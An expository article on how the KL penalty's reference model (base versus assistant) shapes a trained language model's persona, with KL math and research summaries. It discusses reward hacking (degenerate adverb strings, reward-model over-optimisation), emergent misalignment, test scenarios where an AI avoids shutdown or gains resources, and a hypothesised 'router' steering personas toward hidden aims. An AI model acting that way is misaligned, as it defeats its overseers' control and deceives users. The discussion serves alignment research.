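# KL penalties and personas: what a base-model reference and an assistant reference each hold in place

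## The KL penalty, its reference model and the question about personas

In reinforcement learning on a language model, the model writes answers, the answers are scored, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers who do this with human preferences usually add a penalty for drifting away from a frozen earlier model, called the reference model. This is called the KL penalty because they measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

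The reference can be a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, or a model that further training has already made into an assistant. A base model can imitate many characters, so a penalty for diverging from it may let the trained model adopt any character that is reasonably likely under the base model. A penalty for diverging from an assistant may instead preserve that assistant's character. Both claims depend on what the two kinds of model contain and on exactly what the penalty measures.

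### The stages of training

Developers first create a base model by training a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The base model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions. *RLSR* (2025), a paper on instruction following, describes base models that repeat themselves or extend the user's input instead of replying.

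All training after this point is post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became the template, which OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. The first step was supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to give those answers high probability. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The difference between two answers' numbers estimates the log odds that a person will prefer the first to the second.

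Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came last. The model wrote an answer to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the model's probabilities toward answers that scored well. The quality of the score matters so much because the model learns from its own attempts at this stage, without being shown correct answers. The full procedure changed behaviour enough that human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

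For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks whether the final answer is correct or whether the code passes its tests. The result of the check is the reward, which researchers call a verifiable reward. The rest of the training loop stays the same, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) gives a typical rule, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and its PPO runs subtract a KL penalty from that reward, as RLHF does. Many recent recipes for this kind of training leave the penalty out.

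### The objective

Reinforcement learning has its own word for the thing under training: a policy, written $\pi$, which here is simply the language model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. With $x$ for a prompt drawn from a set of prompts $D$, $y$ for an answer, $r(x,y)$ for the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

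The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers, and the second is the penalty. The weight $\beta$ sets how much reward the policy must gain to offset one unit of divergence. (Some papers write $\lambda$ or $1/\gamma$ for $\beta$.) The optimal policy under this objective is the reference reweighted toward answers that earn more reward.

The divergence itself is an average, over the policy's answers, of how much likelier each answer has become:

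$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the reference replies to a prompt formally 90% of the time and in slang 10% of the time, we can treat formal and slang replies as two outcomes. A policy that uses slang half the time then has a divergence of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.51 nats. A policy that always uses slang has a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. In general, a policy that always produces an outcome with reference probability $p$ has a divergence of ln(1/$p$) nats. Because of the logarithm, the divergence for a one-in-a-million outcome is 13.8 nats, only six times the divergence for a one-in-ten outcome.

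How much each nat of KL counts against the reward depends on $\beta$ and on the reward's scale. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) scaled the reward to have a variance of 1 over answers from the original model, and used a $\beta$ of 0.1 when they trained a model to summarise news articles. At those settings, moving from using slang one time in ten to using it every time would add a penalty of 0.23 standard deviations of reward, which a fairly small gain in reward would outweigh.

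KL divergence is not symmetric. The objective above uses the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's answers. Swapping the two models gives the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the reference's answers. The slang example shows how differently the two behave.

| Policy's chance of slang (reference: 10%) | Reverse KL, in nats | Forward KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|
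| 0% | 0.11 | infinite |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 2.22 | 3.82 |
| 100% | 2.30 | infinite |

Under the reverse KL, a policy can stop using slang altogether with a penalty of a tenth of a nat. Under the forward KL, the penalty for the same change is infinite, because the policy gives zero probability to answers that the reference might produce. The reverse KL therefore penalises outputs that are unlikely under the reference, but lets a policy abandon likely outputs if it concentrates on other likely ones. Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reverse direction as the usual one for the penalty. He also shows that supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL, measured from the example answers to the model. Forward-KL versions of the RLHF objective also exist, and *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference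 Models* (2025) solves one alongside the standard form.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if the reference gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, no policy with a finite reverse KL penalty can produce that answer. Language models ordinarily give every string of tokens some positive probability, however tiny, so in practice the penalty discourages answers that are very unlikely under the reference but doesn't rule them out.

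A last detail concerns length. A model writes an answer token by token, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t \ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Training code computes this form by sampling an answer from the policy, looking up the log-probability that each of the two models gives to each token, and subtracting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the code applies the penalty at every token and adds the reward once, at the end of the answer.

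Totals and per-token averages are easy to confuse. In one set of experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training so that the total divergence came to 10 nats over 24-token continuations, or 0.42 nats per token. Over a 500-token answer, the same total would average 0.02 nats per token, which looks like almost no change. Yet a total of 10 nats is enough to make the trained model always do something the reference does once in 22,000 tries. The divergence can also be spread unevenly. A single token where the answer takes an unusual turn can account for most of it, while later tokens add very little because each is unsurprising given what came before.

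### Why researchers added the penalty

The idea is older than chat assistants. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained networks to compose melodies and propose drug-like molecules. A network trained only to predict the next note produced melodies without musical structure, so they rewarded it for obeying rules of music theory. Because they did not trust those rules to capture everything that makes a melody good, they also kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised divergence from it. The penalty was meant to help the trained network retain what it had learned from real melodies and keep producing varied ones.

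Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to large language models and gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs. It keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because human raters judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic.

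They also trained a small model without the penalty, using a classifier that recognises positive product reviews as a mock reward. The model produced strings of repeated adverbs ("easily easily easily") that scored well but meant nothing. With the penalty, allowing more divergence raised the reward but made the text less natural.

Later papers raise the same two concerns, fluency and a flawed reward, with different emphasis. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and from producing outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues mention only over-optimisation of the reward model. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes the reference as an "anchor policy" meant to keep the policy away from text that the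 reward model scores highly but a reader would find worthless.

The second worry is well founded. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers split their preference data into halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the reward model that wasn't used to train the policy gave the lower score. The policy had begun to raise its score from one particular reward model more than it improved its answers.

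In the same paper, though, the penalty did very little to prevent this. Its weight was 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed under 100 nats, so the penalty typically lowered the reward by less than 0.1. On that paper's scale, a person would prefer an answer scoring 0.1 higher about 52.5% of the time. The researchers wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

None of these papers mentions keeping a character in place when introducing the penalty. Lambert's textbook comes closest, remarking that the starting model has a style the developer would like to stay close to. Style and character overlap, and Jaques and colleagues aimed to retain what a network learned from its data, which would include a character if the data had taught one. But the designers were guarding against gibberish and a bad score, and a penalty that works for those purposes may not keep a character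 in place.

An accident during the work of Ziegler and colleagues shows the difference. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model pursued negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low marks. With the sign reversed, these continuations earned the highest reward, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The penalty kept the "maximally bad" output fluent, as it was designed to, but it was not designed to keep the output decent. This was one accident rather than a measurement, and the reversed reward pushed hard in one direction.

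### Which model served as the reference

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2, an OpenAI text predictor with 774 million parameters, as the reference. For their summarisation tasks, they used the pretrained model unchanged except for a temperature setting that makes likely tokens somewhat likelier. For the style tasks, they first trained it further on BookCorpus, a collection of books. This narrowed the range of text the model predicted, but it was still only predicting text, so in both cases the reference counts as a base model in the sense used here.

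A year later, Stiennon and colleagues instead used a reference model that had been fine-tuned with supervision to summarise Reddit posts. It was trained for one task and hardly had a persona. The reference for InstructGPT, in 2022, was a model fine-tuned on example answers to many kinds of requests, which is much closer to an assistant with a recognisable manner.

Reinforcement learning had also made the model worse at some public benchmarks. To repair this, Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to text from GPT-3's pretraining data. In the version of InstructGPT that they evaluated most, the KL penalty therefore pulled the policy toward an assistant-like model, while the added term pulled it toward ordinary internet text.

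The fine-tuned reference is still the usual choice. According to Lambert's textbook, which describes practice as of 2026, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. The base model remains relevant because some developers now skip supervised fine-tuning and start reinforcement learning directly from it. Lambert's lecture shows such a run on OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The run used a penalty weight of zero but still logged divergence from a reference.

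From GPT-2 to InstructGPT, the reference was always the model from which reinforcement learning started, so it changed when the starting point changed. This history is therefore poor evidence of how the reference affects a model's character, because any difference between a model trained in 2019 and one trained in 2022 could come from either the starting point or the reference. A fair comparison would start two runs from the same model and penalise them toward different references.

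### The argument about personas

Here, a persona is a character with stable traits that a model can imitate and that shapes its answers across many prompts, such as a patient teacher, a flatterer, or a conspiracy-minded forum poster. The assistant persona is the one that post-training makes the model usually adopt in a chat. A reference model gives each persona a prior weight, $w$, the probability that it answers a given prompt as that persona.

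The argument that the choice of reference decides what happens to the persona has five premises.

1. **A base model is a mixture over personas.** Faced with a prompt, it behaves as if it first drew a character at random, each with its prior weight, and then wrote the answer in that character's voice.
2. **Moving from the mixture to one of its components is cheap.** A policy that always answers as a persona of prior weight $w$ pays no more than ln(1/$w$) nats. For a persona that the base adopts one time in twenty, that is 3 nats for the entire answer.
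3. **A penalty toward the base therefore permits any persona of moderate prior weight.** To permit is not to produce: the reward still has to favour one persona over another. The claim is that the penalty will not stand in the way when it does.
4. **A post-trained assistant is concentrated on one persona.** Nearly all its weight lies on the assistant persona, and every other character has become very improbable.
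5. **A penalty toward the assistant therefore holds that persona.** Each alternative now has a tiny $w$ and a correspondingly large ln(1/$w$). The price stays finite, so "holds" can only mean that departures are expensive.

The third premise follows from the first two if $\beta$ is small enough that a few nats don't matter, and the fifth follows from the fourth if $\beta$ is large enough that many nats do. Someone could accept the first three premises but reject the fourth, arguing that post-training leaves most of the base model's characters easy to reach. There are also two reasons to doubt the fifth even if the fourth is true. At a weight of 0.001, 100 nats add only 0.1 to the penalty, and the penalty applies only to the prompts used in training, while a persona affects responses to all other prompts too. Each premise can be tested by theory or experiment, and the sections below cover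 them in order, beginning with the mixture.

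## Whether a base model is a mixture over personas

The first premise, that a base model answers as if it had first drawn a character at random, can be stated exactly. A base model is a mixture over personas if its probability for an answer is a weighted sum:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=\sum_k w_k(x)\,P_k(y\mid x),\qquad \sum_k w_k(x)=1.$$

Here $P_k(y\mid x)$ is the probability that persona $k$ gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $w_k(x)$ is that persona's prior weight. The weights depend on the prompt, since a question about tax law favors different personas than a request for a ghost story does.

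The sum runs over whole answers, so the character stays the same throughout an answer, and the opening words are evidence about which character it is. A model that drew a new character at every token would change voice in the middle of sentences. Suppose a base model answers as a plain-spoken teacher 80% of the time and as a flatterer 20% of the time. The flatterer opens by praising the question 50% of the time, and the teacher does so 5% of the time. If an answer opens with praise, the flatterer's weight rises from 20% to (0.2 × 0.5)/(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 71%, and more flattery will probably follow. The premise is testable. If it holds, the traits in each answer should fit a single character, and repeated samples from one prompt should show different characters.

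People often make the looser claim that a base model can imitate many characters. This requires only that some prompt brings out each character, whatever weight the character has on other prompts. For example, a model that talks like a pirate only when a user asks it to can imitate a pirate, but the pirate's prior weight on ordinary prompts is close to zero. The KL penalty depends on the characters' weights on the training prompts.

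In one sense the premise is trivially true, because anyone can write any distribution over answers as a mixture, for instance by treating each possible answer as its own component. The premise has content only if the components keep recognisable traits across many prompts and personas other than the most common have weights that aren't tiny. The personas don't need to account for everything the model writes, because the bound in the next section requires only that a share $w$ of the base model's probability goes to one persona's answers.

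### Where the idea comes from

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Jacob Andreas, 2022) argues that a network trained to predict text has to infer something about the writer's beliefs and goals, because those affect what comes next. *Simulators*, an essay published the same year by the pseudonymous writer janus, separates the model, which it calls a simulator, from the characters that appear in the text it generates. On this view, a character's goals belong to the character, and the simulator will produce a different character with different goals just as readily.

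Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds came closest to describing a mixture in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They illustrated the idea with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object hasn't settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. They suggested that character works the same way, with many candidates still possible at any point and each new line of the conversation ruling some out.

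Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, from February 2026, gives the fullest statement of the idea. It proposes that a network learns in pretraining to simulate the characters in its data, including real people, fictional characters and science-fiction robots. Post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, without fundamentally changing what kind of thing it is. In the theory's probabilistic form, pretraining produces a distribution over personas, which includes rival hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted it. The result is still a distribution, and the Assistant's traits largely determine how the post-trained model behaves.

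The theory has several caveats. A model can learn new skills in post-training, such as the syntax for calling software tools. The Assistant need not be one coherent character in every context, and models sometimes simulate it badly or drop out of character altogether. Anthropic is confident that the theory captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but is unsure how complete it is or whether it will still hold as developers make post-training longer and more intensive.

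Only the claim about pretraining bears on the first premise, and the theory puts no numbers on the weights.

### The mixture after a chat prompt

When developers train an assistant, they compute the KL penalty on answers to prompts in chat format, which labels one turn as the user's and the next as the assistant's. The relevant mixture is therefore the base model's mixture over personas after those labels, which is narrower than its mixture over everything it could write.

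*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses base models to simulate people. Its prompts contain an unfinished transcript and no instructions, and the label at the end determines whose turn the model writes. One template reproduces a Reddit thread and ends with the username of the person whose comment the model should write. Another reproduces a conversation between a person and a chatbot and ends with the person's label. If it ended with the chatbot's label, the same base model would have to write the chatbot's reply instead.

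Under Bayes' rule, a persona's weight after a chat prompt is proportional to its weight over all text times the probability of that prompt in text featuring the persona. Suppose assistants appear in one document in 1,000, and half of those documents use chat format, compared with one in 100,000 other documents. Assistants then make up 98% of the mixture after a chat prompt. Suppose also that conspiracy-minded forum posters write 5% of all text, but only one in a million of their documents uses chat format. After a chat prompt, their weight falls from one in 20 to about one in 10,000, and a model that always answers as one of them has a KL divergence from the base model of 9.2 nats instead of 3.0. These numbers are invented, but they show that a base model could be a broad mixture over all text and still be concentrated on one character where the penalty applies.

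### Base models that already answer as assistants

Refusals give a rough picture of the mixture after a chat prompt, because declining a harmful request is typical of an assistant. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) assumes that base models do not refuse, but also finds that a direction in the network's internal activity that controls refusal in chat models already responds to harmful prompts in the corresponding base models. For this measurement, the base models received only the instruction, without any chat format.

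*Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports wide variation among three newer base models. Given 200 harmful requests directly, the Qwen model refused 97.5%, the LLaMA model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%.

None of these figures is a persona's prior weight. The 48% comes from a test that took only each model's most likely continuation, so it is the share of requests for which that continuation was a refusal. Many characters would also refuse some of the same requests, including a pharmacist or a forum moderator. Still, it would be odd for a model to refuse nearly every harmful request if it were drawing evenly on everyone who writes online. Even the Qwen figure leaves some room for compliance. If 97.5% were the probability of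 refusal on each request, compliance would have a probability of 2.5%, and making it certain would require 3.7 nats of KL divergence.

The obvious explanation is that recent pretraining data contain chatbot transcripts. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and its answers have been spreading across the web since. *Base LLMs refuse too* offers some support. In two newer models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base model already had, but this pattern did not hold for LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT.

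Chatbot transcripts in the training data can't fully explain why base models refuse. In the comments under *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of the researchers described running the same test on Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a text collection from 2020. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user and the assistant, and 100% when the prompt also described a chat with a helpful, detailed and polite assistant. The model was weak, and many of its refusals were incompetent. But human assistants also turn down requests, so a network can learn something about refusal from ordinary text. The jump from 13% to 100% also shows how much a short description can shift the weights on different personas.

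*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) found a similar sensitivity using examples instead of a description. The usual way to make a base model act as an assistant is to show it several instructions with their answers. The researchers took a prompt with four such pairs, one of which contained a refusal, and deleted the instructions. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B then handled both harmless and unsafe requests about as well as with the complete pairs. A few samples of how the assistant talks were enough to make the models act as one, as we would expect if a base model is a mixture over personas.

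Some researchers now deliberately include assistant text in pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turns web pages that a classifier rates as seriously harmful into dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant explains why it won't help. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. In a test of attacks on base models, before any fine-tuning, the success rate fell from 9.9% to 2.9%, and to 1.0% with a second version of the method.

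Models like these still count as base models, but they would behave partly like assistants when used as references for a KL penalty. The difference between a base reference and an assistant reference is therefore a matter of degree, and it was probably larger for GPT-2 in 2019 than for a base model released in 2026.

### Changing the persona through pretraining data

If a base model learns what an assistant is like from its data, changing how AI is described in that data should change the assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models from scratch. Their term "alignment prior" means the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when prompted to act as a particular persona. This is close to the model's mixture over personas after a chat prompt, with the behaviours sorted into good and bad.

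They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI with a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, amounting to about 1% of the total. These documents, which included news articles, research papers and science fiction, showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other.

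To measure the result, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. In each question, an AI faces a difficult situation and has two possible actions. The misaligned action would help with many different goals, for instance by letting the AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. In one question, the AI chooses between building a successor loyal to its developers' specification and one loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not in those drawn from textbooks.

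| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Changing 1% of the text cut misaligned choices by a factor of five. The drop on the textbook questions matters more than the drop on the article questions, because it suggests that the documents changed a general trait rather than only teaching the model particular answers. The documents about misaligned AI had a much weaker effect, which did not carry over to the textbook questions.

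The change is smaller than it looks when measured as a KL penalty. If each model's average rate of choosing the misaligned action held on every question, always choosing that action would incur a penalty of 0.8 nats with the ordinary model as the reference and 2.4 nats with the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

The differences partly persisted after post-training. The team gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on the positive documents. When the positive documents were added made little difference. The misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2% when they were added only in the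 last 1% of base training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's limits. The models are small, the team trained each only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in a real situation. The post-training also included no reinforcement learning on a verifiable reward.

The results would also look the same if the model had a single, blended idea of an AI assistant that picks the misaligned action 45% of the time. Under a mixture, some draws would give a consistently misaligned assistant and others a consistently aligned one, so a model that chose badly on one question would tend to choose badly on the next one in the same conversation. The experiment could not test for this pattern because it asked each question in a separate conversation.

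### Characters inside the network

Researchers can also look for characters in a network's internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three chat models to play 275 roles and recorded each model's average activity in each role as it answered the same 240 questions. They looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In every model, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The model's default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end. They call the direction from the average role to the default assistant the Assistant Axis.

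Much of this structure comes from pretraining. When the researchers fed the chat version's answers into the base version of Gemma 2 27B, they found nearly the same main directions. They then took the axis from two chat models and pushed the activity of the matching base models along it as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Pushing toward the assistant end produced more completions about therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer that mentioned a religious or spiritual purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters in the base model, and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

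This is good evidence that base models represent characters and that the future assistant resembles some of them, but weaker evidence about how much weight each character has in the mixture. Feeding a base model text that another model wrote shows how the base model represents a character, but not how often it would produce that character unprompted. The sentence openings were also not in chat format, so the completions sample the wider mixture, with an artificial push added.

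*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) ran its experiments on models that had already been through instruction tuning. Drawing on those experiments, Lambert remarks in *Opening the black box of character training* (2025) that "some base models like Qwen have much more rigidly defined internal personalities" than Llama or Gemma. "Base" here means only the starting point for character training, though the remark is often misread as evidence that Qwen's pretrained model is a more concentrated mixture over personas.

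Researchers trained three models to take on 11 personas, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. They then placed each trained model in a conversation whose first answer came from the original model, asked it to continue, and had a classifier guess the persona from the new answer. The classifier scored 0.95 out of 1 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, and 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The gap was wider after only the first of two training stages, when the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen. Qwen's instruction-tuned persona seems harder to displace. It is unknown whether this is due to pretraining or instruction tuning, but pretraining may play a part, since a Qwen base model had a refusal rate of 97.5%.

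### Does the theory predict anything?

Much of the support for the persona selection model comes from results its proponents knew before they wrote the theory down. After publication, one critic argued that they could have claimed the opposite results as support too. The critic's example was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Proponents explain this by saying that insecure code is evidence of a malicious author. But most insecure code comes from programmers who don't know better, so if the trained model had stayed harmless, the critic argued, proponents would have explained that just as easily.

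One of the theory's authors replied that the code in the experiment looked egregious, with security holes inserted into otherwise simple tasks for no reason. The author also argued that the prevalence of careless programmers does not affect the comparison. If malicious people write such code more often than others do, training on it should raise the weight of malicious characters, however low it was before. The critic was not persuaded, but conceded that it was harder to explain away another example, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds began answering unrelated questions as though it were the nineteenth century.

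The reply establishes which way the weights should move but not how far, and the critic's demand for surprising predictions made in advance is fair. The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues comes closer to meeting that demand, because the hypothesis that stories about bad AI produce bad AI predates their changes to the data. The results were mixed. Positive documents had the effect the hypothesis implies, but after post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, which a simple account based on weights does not predict.

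### Are there separate characters to mix?

The variation among roles that Lu and colleagues measured looks more like a space with a few main directions than a list of characters, so a neural network need not contain such a list. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of that variation. On ordinary chat answers, those directions explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in the network's activity, and the rest probably reflects content and syntax. Base models also produce text that belongs to no character, such as the endless repetition that *RLSR* describes.

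This objection matters less for the KL penalty than one might expect, because the penalty depends only on the probabilities of answers, not on how the network produces them. If 5% of a base model's answers to a prompt read like a flatterer's, a policy can move entirely to those answers with a KL divergence of about 3 nats, whether the network contains a separate flatterer or produces the answers from a blend of scales.

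The objection does weaken the idea that each persona has one true prior weight. In a continuous space, the weight depends on how narrowly someone describes the persona. Flatterers might have a weight of 5%, but flatterers who also conceal their mistakes must have less, because they are a subset. Each added trait lowers the weight, but only slightly if it usually accompanies the others. The premise is therefore safest as a claim about broad ways of answering. After a chat prompt, a modern base model gives substantial probability to assistant-like answers and some to others, in proportions that differ widely between models.

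### Behaviour that belongs to no persona

Anthropic's researchers leave open whether personas account for all the goal-directed behaviour of a trained assistant. At one extreme, the "shoggoth" view holds that the network itself is an alien agent that wears the assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the simulation without any goals of its own, and all the goals belong to the personas. The "router" view falls between these. It holds that the network learns a simple mechanism in post-training that chooses which persona to show, and that these choices may serve an aim that none of the personas has.

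These views mostly concern models after post-training, and few people think a base model has goals of its own. In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. It completed the message with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had changed what the model wrote even in the user's voice, which doesn't fit a strict version of the operating-system view.

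A penalty toward a base model restrains a shoggoth more easily than a router in one respect. An alien agent that wrote alien text would incur a large penalty, because the base model would assign that text a very low probability. A router could stay within text that is plausible under the base model. Suppose a model learns to switch from a dry persona to a flirtatious one whenever the user seems bored. The penalty on the flirtatious answers depends on their probability under the base model, and the timing adds nothing to it, even though the timing is what serves the aim of keeping the user engaged.

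## The cost of moving from a mixture to one persona

Under the second premise, a policy can move from a mixture to one of its personas with a KL divergence from the mixture of at most ln(1/$w$) nats. If the base model is a mixture, this is a theorem with a short proof. But a small divergence only makes the move possible. The persona the policy ends up with depends on the reward and on how much the objective favours its best policy over the alternatives.

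### A bound that does not depend on length

The base model's probability for an answer is a sum with one term for each persona. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\ge\;w_k(x)\,P_k(y\mid x).$$

Dividing and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{P_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w_k(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of the persona from the base model is the average of the left-hand side over the persona's answers. Since the inequality holds for every answer, it also holds for the average. The bound doesn't depend on the answer's length, so a persona with a weight of 1% has a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats whether it writes one line or fifty pages.

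| Prior weight of the persona | Maximum KL divergence, in nats | Penalty at β = 0.05 | Penalty at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.0046 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 0.46 | 0.0092 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.69 | 0.0138 |

With a 0/1 verifiable reward and a β of 0.001, a persona that the base model adopts once in a million answers makes up for its KL penalty if it passes 1.4 percentage points more often than the base model does. With a β of 0.05, it would have to pass 69 points more often.

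The penalty is at most ln(1/$w$), and it is smaller when the persona overlaps with the rest of the mixture. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $P_k/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for an answer equals the persona's weight after seeing the answer, divided by its weight before. An answer that only that persona would give raises its weight to 1 and incurs the full penalty of ln(1/$w$). If a user asks for the capital of France, a teacher and a flatterer may both reply "Paris", which hardly changes the weights and so incurs almost no penalty.

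*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves a closely related result for a pass/fail check. If a policy gives only answers that pass, in the same proportions as the reference does, its divergence from the reference is exactly ln(1/$A$), where $A$ is the share of the reference's answers that pass. The result is exact because no answer can both pass and fail.

The KL penalty also applies on every prompt, because the objective averages the divergence over prompts. Suppose a persona has a weight of 5% on half the training prompts and one in a million on the other half. A policy that always adopts it has a divergence of up to 3.0 nats on the first half and 13.8 on the second, or 8.4 on average. A policy can lower this average by adopting the persona only on prompts where its weight is high.

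### Why the cost comes early

Most of the KL penalty comes from the words that reveal the character. If an opening changes the persona's weight from $w$ to $w'$, the total log-ratio so far is ln($w'/w$). Since the weight can't exceed 1, the rest of the answer can add at most ln(1/$w'$).

In the earlier example of the flatterer, most of the KL penalty can come from the opening. Opening with praise raised the flatterer's weight from 20% to 71%, which adds ln(0.71/0.2), or 1.27 nats, to the penalty. The maximum for the whole answer is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats. Everything after the opening can add at most 0.34 nats, because the base model assigns a higher probability to flattery once the answer has opened with praise.

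A habit adds much more KL divergence if the base model does not learn to expect it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses this fact to analyze a different problem, in which a model degrades its reasoning to make its final answers agree. It argues that if the model departs from its reference by at least a fixed amount at a constant fraction of positions, the KL divergence grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. Suppose a policy ends every sentence with a rhyme, and the reference gives each rhyme a probability of 10% however many have come before. The KL divergence over a hundred sentences is then 230 nats. If the reference instead gives a weight of 10% to a poet who always rhymes, and treats the first rhyme as the sign of that poet, the total is 2.3 nats.

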